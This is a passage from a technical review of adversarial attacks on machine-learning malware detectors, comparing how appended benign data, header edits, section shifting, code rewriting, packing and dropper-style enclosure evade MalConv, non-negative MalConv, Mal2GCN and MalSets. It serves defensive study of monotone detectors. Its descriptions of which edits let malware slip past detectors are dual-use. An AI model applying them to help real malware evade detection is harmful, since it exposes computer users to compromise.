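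Preserving a program's behaviour was often harder than changing how a model classified it. Only one sample in Debski's first batch passed the sandbox check. Ceschin and colleagues found that even appending data, which the Windows loader ignores, caused problems for some malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

### How each kind of edit affected the models

Successful contestants appended data, added content from benign files or packed the samples, as VMRay's *Risky Business Podcast 3 Approaches That Evade Static Machine Learning Detection* summarises. Ceschin and colleagues' results are the most informative because they tried several kinds of edit separately before combining them.

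| Kind of edit | Effect on a raw-byte model's input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes at the end | New windows replace padding | MalConv lost the most detections, and the other two models lost fewer |
| Text from benign programs at the end | New windows replace padding | All three models lost many detections once the text exceeded 10,000 strings |
| Header fields that Windows ignores | A few bytes change in the opening windows | Only six samples evaded detection |
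| Packing, plus added data | Most of the original bytes disappear | All three models failed, but some samples stopped working |
| Enclosing the sample in a new program, plus benign data | The original bytes move, and a new header and new windows appear | All 50 samples evaded all three models |

Random bytes had a much larger effect once they exceeded 1 MB. Ceschin and Botacin later described the non-negative model as "not so affected" by random bytes. The tree model also resisted them fairly well, but not large amounts of benign text. It has no monotonicity constraint, and several of its features describe the file as a whole. According to CrowdStrike, appended text can change features such as the file's size, the size of the appended part and the entropy of the entire file.

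Ceschin and colleagues replaced the values of header fields, including version numbers and a checksum, with those from a benign program. They concluded that the tree model relied on other characteristics. Debski, however, found that a single optional header entry was enough to make the tree model call a file benign in about 90% of cases. The findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the header.

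Debski needed a separate edit for the two raw-byte models. He scored the programs on his own computer with both models, picked a few that both scored as clearly benign, and appended them whole to the malware, which changed both models' classifications. The method has the same form as the good-word attack on spam filters, with entire programs in place of words, and it should have had little or no effect on a monotone detector.

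Packing had mixed results. With one popular packer, the tree model flagged more malware after packing than before, and adding benign text to the packed files did not help them evade detection. Ceschin and colleagues tested the same packer on samples from MalShare, a public malware collection. For samples that were not already packed, packing raised the tree model's detection rate from 67.23% to 88.12%. The non-negative model's rate barely changed, from 54.77% to 56.43%. When the team used a different packer and also appended data, the samples evaded all three models, but some no longer ran.

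Their final method enclosed each sample in a new program with an ordinary header and sections. When it runs, the new program writes the original malware to disk and starts it. The team then appended text and other data from Windows' own files. Debski had considered a similar method but rejected it because he thought the rules forbade self-extracting files.

Non-negative weights address append attacks, but enclosing a file does more than append to it. Enclosure keeps all the original bytes but puts a new header before them and may shift their positions within MalConv's windows. Its success on all 50 samples is therefore weaker evidence against the constraint than the success of appending benign text directly to the original files.

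Commercial products also detected the same altered files less often, with the detection rate on VirusTotal falling for every sample, in some cases by almost half. MRG Effitas found that appending bytes alone rarely evaded antivirus engines, which could still recognise the original code by its signature, but that adding sections evaded some of them.

The method has drawbacks for an attacker. The altered files were generally at least twice as large as the originals. They also shared an outer program and much of the added text, so they resembled one another. SECRET suggests that a defender could use this similarity to detect them.

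### Why appending worked on a model meant to resist it

Benign text made many samples look harmless, which would be unlikely if the non-negative model could detect only evidence of maliciousness, as Elastic describes it.

The output layer is the most likely reason the non-negative model failed. Ceschin and colleagues write that the contest's MalConv had "a softmax output for each class" and that the non-negative model had an identical structure. A softmax would remove the non-negative model's guarantee, so adding benign text could lower a file's malware score.

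Their description closely follows MalConv's general design, so it could differ from the contest's code in some details. The organisers gave contestants the code and parameters, so checking the last layer would show whether it has one output or two. If it has one, the failure must have another explanation.

The content of the appended bytes seems to have mattered. Benign text strongly affected the non-negative model, but the model resisted random bytes better than MalConv did in the largest such test, which added 4 MB, enough to replace all the padding in a 2 MB input. The main alternative explanation is lost padding, which Fleshman and colleagues blamed for the few files that evaded MalConv+ in 2018, when content had not mattered. But any appended bytes replace padding, so its loss alone probably does not explain why benign text had a strong effect.

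The comparison doesn't entirely rule out padding. Random bytes resemble compressed or encrypted code, which a detector may have learned to treat as suspicious. If so, the random bytes could have replaced the evidence of malware that the padding had provided, while ordinary text did not.

### A rough test of monotonicity

In one of Ceschin and colleagues' examples, the non-negative model rated a malicious file as malware with 75.09% confidence and a benign file, the Windows kernel program ntoskrnl.exe, as harmless with 73.32% confidence. The team then enclosed the malware in their new program and added data from the kernel file. The model rated the result as harmless with 98.65% confidence.

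In a monotone detector, a file that contains all the windows of two other files must score at least as high as either of them. The combined file should therefore have scored at least 75.09%, the malware's score. Instead, it scored far below even the 26.68% that the benign file received by itself.

This would be a clear violation if the combined file really contained all the original windows, but there are several reasons why it might not:

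- The team extracted strings or bytes from benign files, so the combined file may have included only part of the kernel program.
- The model may not have read all the added data, because the contest allowed files larger than MalConv's usual input.
- Both the malware and the benign data could have shifted relative to the window boundaries.

A monotone detector could therefore produce these three scores if the relevant windows were lost, but that would still be surprising. The added data came from Windows system files, and the non-negative model flagged most such files when it scanned them separately. A large amount of this data should normally contain something that such a detector would flag.

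In the full list of results, the non-negative model gave 20 of the 50 altered files the same benign score, 98.41%, and gave another ten a score of 98.65%. These files contained malware from many families, so in most cases the malware apparently had no effect on the score. The outer program and the added data, which the files shared, must have determined it.

This could happen with max pooling in two ways. Shifting the malware's bytes may have destroyed the patterns that the model had detected in the original, or the shared content may have produced higher outputs than the malware in every channel that mattered, and the head may then have treated those high outputs as evidence of a harmless file. Only the second explanation requires a model that isn't monotone, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which is correct.

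A cleaner test would append a benign file directly to the malware, starting at a window boundary. Both files would have to fit within the input limit, and the header would stay unchanged. If the malware score fell below the original's and lost padding was not the cause, the model could not be monotone.

### Thresholds and false positives

The organisers adjusted each model's threshold so that it would detect all the samples before anyone altered them. Elastic warns that none of the models was fit for production use as a result. The tree model flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000 benign files, but both versions of MalConv flagged more than half. (Ceschin and colleagues list one sample that MalConv already rated as benign, which may be a misprint.)

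Ceschin and colleagues measured false positives on the 448 programs and 2,422 shared libraries in a fresh Windows installation. The last column below gives their detection rates for the MalShare samples that had not been packed.

| Model | Windows programs flagged | Windows libraries flagged | Malware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 71.21% | 56.40% | 65.35% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 87.72% | 80.55% | 54.77% |
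| LightGBM trees | 0% | 0% | 67.23% |

The non-negative model flagged about 82% of all the Windows files but only about 55% of the malware. Reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate on these two sets of files. Debski found a similar problem with the programs installed on his own computer, where both raw-byte models had false positive rates above 70%, while the tree model's rate stayed below 5%.

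A badly chosen threshold cannot be the only cause. A detector that ranks malware above harmless files reasonably well flags a larger share of the malware at every threshold. The non-negative model flagged a larger share of the Windows files, so it must have ranked many of them above much of the malware. The difference is too large to ignore, even though the MalShare sample was small and Windows' own files are not typical of all benign software.

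This makes the contest model very different from the MalConv+ that Fleshman and colleagues tested in 2018, which had a sigmoid output and a far lower false positive rate. The low evasion rate in that test is consistent with the contestants' perfect scores because the two results come from different attacks on models with different training data, thresholds and probably output layers.

Half of the samples started with a malware score below 60% on the non-negative model, so some may have needed only a small reduction in score. But low thresholds also made evasion harder, because an attacker had to reduce the score further before the verdict changed. To evade a model that flags seven out of eight Windows programs, a file must score lower than most genuine Windows software.

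Weak initial scores do not explain the size of the changes either. After Ceschin and colleagues' edits, the non-negative model gave 46 of the 50 samples a malware score below 10%, so even a detection threshold of 10% would have missed them. The sample with the highest initial score went from 98.83% malware to 94.59% benign.

The perfect scores also differ from usual evasion rates because contestants could test files locally without limit and kept changing them until they succeeded. The organisers did not record how many attempts each kind of edit needed. The contest can show that a determined white-box attacker could defeat this particular model, but not how often a fixed attack would succeed or how a non-negative MalConv with a single output and a usable threshold would have performed.

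SECRET reports that detectors in the 2020 contest had to flag fewer than 1% of benign files and miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones. Neither version of MalConv would have qualified with its 2019 threshold.

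## Later attack studies: changing headers, sections and code

Researchers have also attacked raw-byte detectors by changing bytes the detectors already read, in a file's header, between its sections or in its code. Non-negative weights don't guarantee protection against these edits, because an edit can change the window of bytes that made the detector flag the file.

When an attack destroys the window that gave a channel its maximum, the channel's pooled value can fall as far as its largest output over the untouched windows. In an ordinary network, the destroyed window may also have held evidence that the file is harmless, and losing that evidence raises the score, which can offset the drop. This offset can't happen in a monotone detector, because no content lowers its score and so removing content never raises it.

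The constraint still prevents an attacker from adding evidence that a file is harmless, although the attacker can change bytes to remove evidence of malware. An invented example has two channels and a bias of −0.5. The head weights are +1.0 and −1.5 in an ordinary network, and +1.0 and 0 in a non-negative one. The header window outputs 0.9 and 0.0, and windows in the rest of the file output at most 0.8 and 0.1. An attacker then edits the header, which changes its window's outputs to 0.0 and 0.7.

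| Network | Sum before the edit | Sum after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 − 0.15 − 0.5 = +0.25 | 0.8 − 1.05 − 0.5 = −0.75 |
| Non-negative | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 |

After the edit, only the ordinary network misses the file. If the rest of the file reached 0.3 on the first channel, the non-negative sum would drop to −0.2 and both networks would miss it. An evasion rate for ordinary MalConv therefore doesn't carry over to MalConv+. It could be too high, because the attacker has fewer options, or too low, because removing less evidence may be enough to evade MalConv+.

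### Header edits

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, first examined which bytes MalConv relies on. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. It compares the file x with a neutral baseline x′ and gives input i the share

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

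where f is the malware score and α moves from the baseline to the file. The shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). The baseline was an empty file, which MalConv sees as nothing but padding. A file full of zero bytes would not have been neutral, because MalConv gave it a malware score of 20%.

In the plotted breakdown, the main PE header fields contributed more than any other part of the file, although the code section also had a large influence. Some bytes in the old MS-DOS header pushed MalConv's output towards "malicious" and others towards "benign", even though modern Windows ignores almost all of that header.

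For a fully non-negative network with a zero vector for padding, the same analysis could not give any byte a negative share, because every xᵢ would be at least as large as the baseline's zero and no slope could be negative. The header could still have a large positive share, which an attacker could try to remove.

Demetrio and colleagues then attacked the same network, Anderson and Roth's copy of MalConv with a 1 MB input limit. Their white-box attack changed at most 58 bytes, all in the MS-DOS header, and 52 of 60 malicious files (87%) evaded detection. These bytes all lie in the first of roughly 2,100 windows, so changing one window was enough for most files.

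The attack was tested only on ordinary MalConv. The result shows that the header can determine MalConv's verdict, but not whether the edits worked by removing signs of malware or by adding signs of harmlessness. Only removing signs of malware would help against MalConv+. A non-negative network would resist this attack on any file that it would still flag if the first window were ignored.

*Dissecting Malware in the Wild* (2021) compared many kinds of edit on MalConv, using two public collections of attack software. Edits to the MS-DOS header tended to be the most successful. The paper suggests this is because some of these edits move the rest of the file, which would matter for a network so dependent on file structure. Some of the software also had trouble detecting header sizes, so the ranking partly reflects how well each attack was programmed.

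One response is to exclude the header from the network's input. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021), in *Malware Makeover*, left headers out when they trained MalConv because attackers can change them easily. Their version still detected 96.08% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, though they expect somewhat lower figures on a more varied dataset than theirs, which covered a narrow period. Excluding the header from a non-negative network would also prevent header edits from bypassing its guarantee.

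### Moving sections

In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) edited header bytes in place, but also enlarged the MS-DOS header and moved the contents of the first section to make room for bytes chosen by the attacker. Enlarging the header or moving the section's contents can shift the original bytes relative to a network's windows without breaking the program.

They attacked three kinds of detector, with and without access to the model's internals:

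- Anderson and Roth's copy of MalConv.
- A deeper convolutional network by Coull and others, which reads only the first 100 KB of a file and preserves some information about where patterns occur.
- Gradient-boosted trees on EMBER's hand-made features.

None of the detectors tested had non-negative weights. All the attacks worked well on MalConv, but only those that moved content worked well on the deeper network. Changing about 2% of the input bytes was enough to evade most of the detectors. The type of activation function and the amount of training data made little difference, so the researchers conclude that a network's architecture matters more for its resistance to attack.

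*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* reports results for the section-shifting attack on unprotected networks. The table shows the percentage of malicious files each network detected for each number of bytes inserted between the headers and the first section.

| Network | No attack | 1,024 bytes | 2,048 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
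| MalConv | 94.2% | 42.0% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| MalConvGCT, a later variant | 95.0% | 79.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

For MalConv, the largest insertion corresponds to an evasion rate of about 62%. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 bytes made no difference.

These figures don't separate the effect of the inserted bytes from the effect of moving the existing ones. Inserted bytes can't lower the score of a monotone network such as MalConv+, but moving existing bytes can, because it changes how they are divided into windows. Inserting uninformative bytes of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the move alone. The move's effect also depends on window size, because all three insertions are multiples of 512 bytes and would normally leave 512-byte windows in the sections intact but change every later 500-byte window.

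### Rewriting the program's instructions

A defender can sometimes strip added bytes or ignore the header, but has to keep the code. Lucas and colleagues changed the code without changing what it does. One set of changes replaced, reordered or reassigned instructions in place. Another moved pieces of code elsewhere in the file and filled the gaps with instructions that have no lasting effect. In both cases, the program runs the new bytes, and many of the windows that a raw-byte network reads are different.

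An optimisation procedure chose among the possible changes. The white-box version kept a change only if the gradient indicated that the change moved the file towards the wrong verdict. The black-box version submitted the changed file to the network and kept the change only if the score moved in the desired direction, so the attacker needed the score, not just the verdict.

Lucas and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained themselves, MalConv and a design from Avast, as well as Anderson and Roth's copy of MalConv. They used 100 malicious files per network and repeated each white-box attack ten times. They counted a file as evading detection if at least one attempt succeeded, which gives higher evasion rates than single attempts.

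- In-place changes evaded at most 52% of the time, on Anderson and Roth's copy.
- Moving code worked far better. It hid at least 92% of the files from every network, even when it made the files only 1% larger.
- Combining the two, with files up to 5% larger, hid every file from the newly trained MalConv. Single attempts succeeded 97% of the time.
- The black-box version, with up to three attempts per file, hid 95% of files from the newly trained MalConv, 92% from Avast's design and 59% from Anderson and Roth's copy.

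These rates are for thresholds with a 0.1% false positive rate. With the newly trained MalConv, 99% of malware files still evaded detection even at a threshold that would flag about a third of benign files.

After up to 200 rounds of random changes to the code, no more than four of the 100 files evaded any of the networks. To fool ordinary MalConv, the changes therefore have to be chosen to push its score toward benign.

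*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that added random noise to the embedded input of an ordinary MalConv. With 40% noise, accuracy fell from 98.70% to 65.54%, but the network still flagged every malicious file. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 68% of the benign files. This was not an attack on working programs, since changing so many bytes at random would break them.

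Lucas and colleagues did not try instruction rewriting on a non-negative network. Non-negative weights would stop the new instructions from adding benign evidence, but would not stop the attack from weakening windows that contain suspicious code. On average, the attack could modify 89% of a program's functions, so little code would be left untouched to keep the malware score high. A high evasion rate against MalConv+ is therefore plausible, but the published results don't establish one.

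Lucas and colleagues also compared their attack with Kreuk and colleagues' append attack, which did about as well on undefended networks. Replacing every section without instructions with zeros reduced the append attack's success to below 15% on the two designs they had trained, but rewritten code still evaded MalConv 92% of the time. The zeroing defence also correctly classified only 93% of benign files. Masking a random quarter of the instruction bytes before classification reduced the success of rewriting to between 0% and 20%, though they doubt that this would stop an attacker who knew about it.

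The rewritten files also evaded some commercial antivirus products. Across 95 malicious files tested on VirusTotal, the median number of engines that detected a file fell from 55 out of 68 to between 33 and 36. Random rewriting reduced it to 43.

### Generated bytes and the non-negative model

Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a non-negative MalConv directly in *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*. Their attack, MalRNN, only appends bytes, so in principle the guarantee covers it. The attacker sees only whether the detector flags a file.

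MalRNN trains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, on 4,329 benign files from a clean Windows installation. The network learns the files' byte patterns and generates similar bytes. The attack adds different generated bytes to a malicious file until it changes the detector's verdict or reaches a limit. The average number of attempts per file fell from about 20 to about eight over the first 300 or so files.

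Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on 6,307 malicious files that all three of their target networks had detected. (The paper also gives the total as 6,037, but the larger number matches its breakdown by type.) They excluded malware that didn't work before the test, and compared VirusTotal behaviour reports from before and after the change. Each method in the table could increase a file's size by up to 40%.

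| Appended content | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | Avast's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 12.29% | 0.67% | 33.95% |
| Sections from benign files | 39.43% | 96.04% | 36.64% |
| Bytes selected using the detector's score | 69.54% | 95.45% | 40.03% |
| Bytes generated by MalRNN | 73.24% | 99.97% | 72.03% |

The non-negative model was the hardest to evade with random bytes but by far the easiest with bytes from benign files. Even copying sections from those files, which requires no learning, let 96% of the malware evade it, although every method should almost always fail against a monotone model.

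Lost padding can't explain these rates if the model used its usual fixed input length. In a test on one category of malware, adding 40% to the file size meant adding 66 KB on average, so the original files averaged about 165 KB. After the attack, they would still fill only a small part of MalConv's 2 MB input, leaving thousands of identical padding windows. Adding random bytes also replaced padding, but it almost never worked. Header edits can't explain the rates either, because the bytes were added at the end of the file.

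A softmax output or a negative weight in the head would explain the results better than the embedding layer, which is an unlikely cause because the max-pooling argument doesn't depend on the embedding values.

Ebrahimi and colleagues may have attacked the same non-negative MalConv model that was used in Endgame's contest, where benign content had also worked much better than random bytes. They obtained their detectors from public repositories and note that non-negative MalConv had featured in the contest. If they attacked the contest's model or a copy of it, the two sets of results amount to one piece of evidence about one implementation. They describe the model using Fleshman and colleagues' training figures, but this doesn't establish that it had the same weights as the model in the 2018 experiment.

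MalRNN's result still matters to anyone who uses such a model, because it shows that a detector called "non-negative MalConv" can resist random bytes almost perfectly but fail against sections copied from ordinary software. Defenders should therefore test with benign content before relying on the guarantee.

### Papers cited as evidence against MalConv+

Kargarnovin et al. cite three papers, by Ceschin et al., Ebrahimi et al. and Lucas et al., as showing that non-negative MalConv is vulnerable to appending. All three do report that a non-negative network failed, but they tested very different things.

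Ceschin and colleagues attacked the contest's non-negative model, which they describe as having a softmax output. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model whose behaviour was clearly not monotone. Lucas and colleagues report in one sentence, without figures, that networks with this defence were as vulnerable to Kreuk and colleagues' attack as undefended ones.

Lucas and colleagues describe the defence as using non-negative weights in the last layer only. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe it the same way in *DRSM* and call it vulnerable to some attacks. Constraining only the last layer is the looser condition discussed earlier, whereas Fleshman and colleagues' implementation constrained every layer.

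Lucas and colleagues' explanation is that adding a feature to the input of a deep network can act like deleting one in a later layer. This is correct for networks with unconstrained hidden layers, but in MalConv a fully constrained head would prevent added input windows from having this effect. The loss function in their attacks also compares separate outputs for the benign and malicious classes. If their non-negative networks also had two outputs, the constraint would have offered no protection.

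The output layer can be checked reliably only in the code, because published descriptions of it conflict. Demetrio and colleagues' 2019 paper describes Anderson and Roth's copy of MalConv as having a softmax output, while *Adversarial EXEmples* describes the same copy as having a sigmoid.

The three papers therefore show that networks presented as using the same idea can fail badly against appended content. They don't refute the guarantee for a network with one output, a fully non-negative head and neutral padding, because it isn't clear that any of them tested such a network.

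### Recompiling a program with added source code

For their source-code attack, Kargarnovin and colleagues added unused code to a malicious program. This code contained text and function calls common in benign Windows software. They created 2,000 variants, with 10% to 500% more lines than the original. The attack was black-box, and the added content didn't depend on any detector's responses.

| Network | Variants detected |
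|---|---|
| MalConv | 7.15% |
| MalConv trained on such variants as well | 35.65% |
| MalConv+ | 0.08% |

The figure for MalConv+ may be an average over several runs, since 0.08% of 2,000 files is 1.6 files. Almost no variant was detectable, and MalConv+ did worse than the network it was meant to improve.

This attack removes nothing from the source code, but it changes much of the compiled file. The compiler places the inserted code between existing pieces, which moves everything after it. Jumps across an insertion then cover a different distance, so the bytes that encode those distances change. New text and function calls also enlarge the tables that the program refers to, which can change references elsewhere in the code. Even unchanged instructions fall at different positions within MalConv's 500-byte windows.

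For the network, this amounts to removing most of the old windows and adding new ones. If the suspicious byte sequences are gone, as Kargarnovin and colleagues suspect, non-negative weights no longer help, and the network's lower recall becomes a disadvantage.

All 2,000 variants came from one program, a C# tool for disguising other malware. They differ in their added code but share the same original code, compiler and file type, so they are far from 2,000 independent tests. A different program might contain a long stretch of suspicious data that survives recompilation.

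Kargarnovin and colleagues also don't report whether MalConv+ detected the original program. MalConv+ missed about 16% of malware in ordinary test files, so there is a real chance that it missed the original too. In that case, the 0.08% would be weak evidence about the attack. Ordinary MalConv probably detected the original, because the evasion rate against it rose with the amount of inserted code and reached 100% before the source had grown by half.

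A stronger test would use many source programs and keep only those that MalConv+ detects when compiled normally. It could also compare benign-looking insertions with meaningless ones of the same length. If both kinds hid the malware equally well from MalConv+, the cause would be changes to the old windows. If the benign-looking insertions worked much better, the network would probably have some way of counting benign evidence.

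### Packing

Packing hides almost all of a program's original byte patterns, so a network can classify the file only from its header, unpacking routine and long stretches of random-looking data. Non-negative weights do not help recover the hidden code.

Packing doesn't always help the attacker, because a detector can learn to treat packed files as suspicious. A monotone detector can learn this too, since the unpacking routine and the random-looking data are present in the file. But some legitimate software is also packed, and a monotone detector can't use signs of legitimacy to clear it.

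When Lucas and colleagues packed malicious files with a widely used packer, the median number of VirusTotal engines that detected them rose from 55 to 59 out of 68. A popular packer had also made some samples easier to detect in the contest. Antivirus companies can recognise and often undo such familiar packers, so these results don't show how a custom packer would affect detection.

The studies of raw-byte networks mostly avoid the problem of packing. Lucas and colleagues attacked only files that showed no sign of packing, because they assumed a defender would unpack files first. Kargarnovin and colleagues acknowledge that packing is a weakness of their detector and of static detectors in general. They suggest running each program in an emulator for a limited number of instructions so that it unpacks itself before detection, though the detector would then no longer be purely static.

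## Monotone detectors on other inputs, and certified raw-byte detectors

MalConv+ detected almost none of the 2,000 variants that Kargarnovin and colleagues compiled from altered source code. Their own detector, Mal2GCN, takes a different input and detected all of them when its weights were also constrained to be non-negative. So non-negative weights can protect against inserted code, provided that inserting code only adds to the detector's input.

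### A detector that uses function calls

A function call graph has one node for each function in a program and a link wherever one function calls another. Mal2GCN extracts the graph with a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions. Mal2GCN describes each function by counting its uses of each of 500 library functions and 500 text strings. Bytes appended to the file don't change these counts, because no function refers to them.

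A graph convolutional network then combines information from functions that call each other. If hⱼ is the vector for function j, one layer computes

hᵢ′ = ReLU(Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢdⱼ))

The sum covers function i and the functions linked to it. W is a table of learned weights, and dᵢ is the number of links that function i has, including one to itself. After two such layers, Mal2GCN averages the vectors of all functions, and a small classifier with a single sigmoid output turns the average into a malware score.

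Mal2GCN+ is the version of Mal2GCN with non-negative weights in every layer. The constraint reduced accuracy from 97.44% to 96.41%, whereas it reduced MalConv's accuracy by 4.5 points on the same files. Recall fell from 97.16% to 95.12%. The false positive rate, inferred from the published figures, also fell, from about 2.2% to 1.8%. Kargarnovin and colleagues don't explain why the constraint reduced Mal2GCN's accuracy so much less than MalConv's.

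The ordinary Mal2GCN detected 40.05% of the variants. Adding 2,000 similar variants to its training data raised this to 75.20%. Mal2GCN+ detected 100%. The original calls and strings remain in their functions after recompiling, so the inserted code only raises some of Mal2GCN's counts.

The 100% result is weak evidence because all the variants came from one program. If Mal2GCN+ detects that program, monotonicity implies that it also detects every variant with more calls and strings in the same functions. The test mostly confirms that the implementation works.

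### Added functions can dilute the score

Kargarnovin and colleagues prove monotonicity by noting that no layer's output, including that of the averaging step, falls when its input rises. The proof holds as long as the number of functions and the links between them stay fixed. Their attack met this condition because it inserted code blocks into existing functions. The proof doesn't cover attackers who add new functions, because that changes the graph.

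Suppose a program has a single function with one suspicious feature, and both the feature's value and W are 1. The function's only link is to itself, so its value after one layer is 1, and so is the average. The attacker then makes it call nine new, empty functions. If each call counts as a link in both directions, the original function now has ten links and its value falls to 1/10. Each new function has two links and a value of 1/√20, or about 0.22. The average is now (0.1 + 9 × 0.22) / 10, or about 0.21. The score falls even though every weight is positive and the attacker removed nothing. With enough empty functions, the average approaches zero and the program scores like one with no suspicious features.

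Taking the maximum over functions wouldn't fix this. In the example the maximum also falls, from 1 to 0.22, because the division by √(dᵢdⱼ) weakens the evidence before pooling. A monotone version would have to add the vectors of linked functions without this division, then pool by maximum or sum. Kargarnovin and colleagues considered average, sum and maximum pooling and chose the average when they tuned the model. They didn't test an attack that adds functions.

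An attacker can also remove features from the input. If a program stores its strings encrypted or looks up library functions while it runs, the corresponding counts disappear. Kargarnovin and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

### Constraining only some of the layers

Kargarnovin and colleagues also trained versions of Mal2GCN with the constraint on only some layers.

| Layers with non-negative weights | Variants detected |
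|---|---|
| None | 40.05% |
| Final classifier only | 8.55% |
| Graph layers only | 98.85% |
| All | 100% |

Constraining only the final classifier was worse than using no constraint. A likely reason is that a non-negative classifier cannot subtract benign evidence, so training leaves all the subtraction to the graph layers. Those layers add up the malicious and benign calls within each function using weights of either sign, so the benign calls that the attack inserted into these functions can cancel the malicious ones.

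Herzog and colleagues saw a similar failure in their Android network when they constrained only its output layer. Their detector MalSets is also constrained only at the output layer, but none of their attacks evaded it. The two designs process features differently before that layer.

### How MalSets works

MalSets takes as input the set of text strings that a program extracts from an Android app, such as permissions, library calls and network addresses. It computes a score in four steps:

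1. A general text-embedding model from OpenAI, which stays fixed during training, turns each string into 3,072 numbers.
2. A small network with unrestricted weights and a final ReLU turns each string's numbers into 200 outputs.
3. For each of the 200 outputs, MalSets keeps the largest value over all the app's strings.
4. A linear layer with non-negative weights combines these values into a score.

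The network processes each string separately, so adding a string cannot change the outputs for the others. The max-pooling argument for MalConv's windows therefore applies here too. A white-box attacker can calculate exactly how each available piece of code would change the score, but none of them will lower it.

Herzog and colleagues contrast this with ordinary networks on yes-or-no features. The first layer of such a network sums the weight vectors of the features present, so benign features can cancel malicious ones before later layers can use them. In their ordinary network, channels associated with malware were active in 28% of apps on average before the attack and 13% after. With max pooling and an unconstrained final layer, the attack couldn't reduce the activity of these channels, but it succeeded by raising the activity of channels associated with benign apps from 63% to 71%. Non-negative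 weights in the final layer stop the benign channels from lowering the score.

Max pooling alone would not have fixed the version of Mal2GCN with a constrained classifier, because the inserted calls changed the vectors of existing functions, much as overwriting bytes changes an existing window in MalConv. Constraining only the final layer is enough when additions are separate items and cannot lower the pooled values.

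Sum pooling also meets the second condition in MalSets, because the ReLU keeps every string's outputs at zero or above. Average pooling doesn't, for the same reason as in a raw-byte network. But with sum pooling, many weak signs of malware can add up in a large, harmless app. The apps in Herzog and colleagues' collection have a median of 199 strings, but some have more than 36,000.

MalSets has the same structure as a MalConv with only its head constrained, except that strings take the place of windows. Herzog and colleagues tested it only on Android apps from one collection, not on raw bytes. Adding a string to a set has none of the side effects that adding bytes can have, such as shifting later windows or replacing padding.

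### What MalSets costs in accuracy

The collection contains 224,965 apps. In each monthly update, every detector received correct labels for the 400 new apps it was least confident about. The table gives F1 scores on unattacked apps and the evasion rate under the white-box attack, averaged over the test months.

| Strings used | Pooling | Final layer | F1 score | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
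| All | Maximum | Unconstrained | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| All (MalSets) | Maximum | Non-negative | 38.4 | 0% |
| All | Sum | Unconstrained | 37.8 | 100% |
| All | Sum | Non-negative | 36.3 | 0% |
| 10,000 from a fixed list | Maximum | Unconstrained | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 from a fixed list | Maximum | Non-negative | 36.9 | 0% |

The results in the MalSets paper don't fully support its abstract, which suggests that the design avoids the usual loss of accuracy and achieves state-of-the-art performance. The constraint lowers the score by 9.7 points, and two of the twelve earlier detectors in the comparison scored higher than MalSets on unattacked apps, at 43.6 and 39.6. However, MalSets greatly improves on earlier monotone detectors, the best of which scored 23.9, and slightly outperforms the ordinary network from which Herzog and colleagues developed it.

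Herzog and colleagues also say that MalSets loses the smallest share of its F1 score when made monotone, 20.2% compared with 22.8% to 64.9% for the earlier designs. But relative loss depends heavily on how good the unconstrained version is. The sum-pooling version loses only 4% because its unconstrained form scored much lower, and it is still the less accurate of the two monotone versions.

The text encoder was meant to help with strings that appear only after training. In this collection, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year, and a detector with a fixed feature list ignores them. Using every string also reduces the share of malware whose features all occur together in some harmless app, from 32% with 10,000 listed features to 3%. Even so, a version with a fixed list of 100,000 features, max pooling and no text encoder reached an F1 score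 of 40.5, higher than MalSets' 38.4. The encoder did improve confidence, which separated correct verdicts from errors better in MalSets than in that version.

Retraining narrows the advantage of the constraint. In another experiment, the attacker altered every malicious app, and some of the altered apps received correct labels and entered the training data. The evasion rate for the unconstrained version of MalSets then fell to 24.5%, and its F1 score was 36.7, compared with 38.4 for MalSets. When the attacker kept altering each app until the detector was confident enough that no analyst would check the app, the unconstrained version's score fell to 30.3. With monthly retraining, the constraint raised the F1 score by between 1.7 and 8.1 points under constant attack and lowered it by 9.7 points when there was no attack.

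The guarantee covers only additions. Removing a harmless string may lower the score if that string supplies the maximum for one of the 200 outputs. Herzog and colleagues write that MalSets is also robust to the removal of benign features because it is monotone, but monotonicity doesn't imply this.

### Every robust detector has a monotone form

Gimenez and colleagues write P ≤ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into program P′ with the available changes. They call a detector robust if, whenever it flags P and P ≤ P′, it also flags P′.

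They show that a detector is robust if its classifier is monotone and the attacker's changes can only raise its features. They also argue that the converse holds, in the sense that any robust detector can be rewritten as some processing of the features followed by a monotone classifier.

To see why, let the processed feature be the verdict, so v is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. Robustness means that v(P) ≤ v(P′) whenever P ≤ P′, so the attacker can never lower v. The monotone classifier then only has to return v. Gimenez and colleagues' proof uses the detector's score instead, and assumes that the attacker can never lower it. Their definition guarantees this only for the verdict, because a detector with a threshold of 0.5 is still robust if an attack lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.7.

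The result proves that a monotone form exists but gives no method for building one. Finding suitable processing can be as hard as building a robust detector.

For raw bytes, the result explains where an order can come from. Byte values themselves have none, so it has to come from the attacker's abilities:

- If the attacker can only append bytes, then P ≤ P′ when P′ starts with all the bytes of P. Taking the maximum over windows respects this order, apart from the exceptions for padding and the last window.
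- If the attacker can set a header field to any value and change it back, every version of the file must get the same verdict. A robust detector can't let its verdict depend on that field.
- If the attacker can swap equivalent instructions, the processing has to give both versions the same value.

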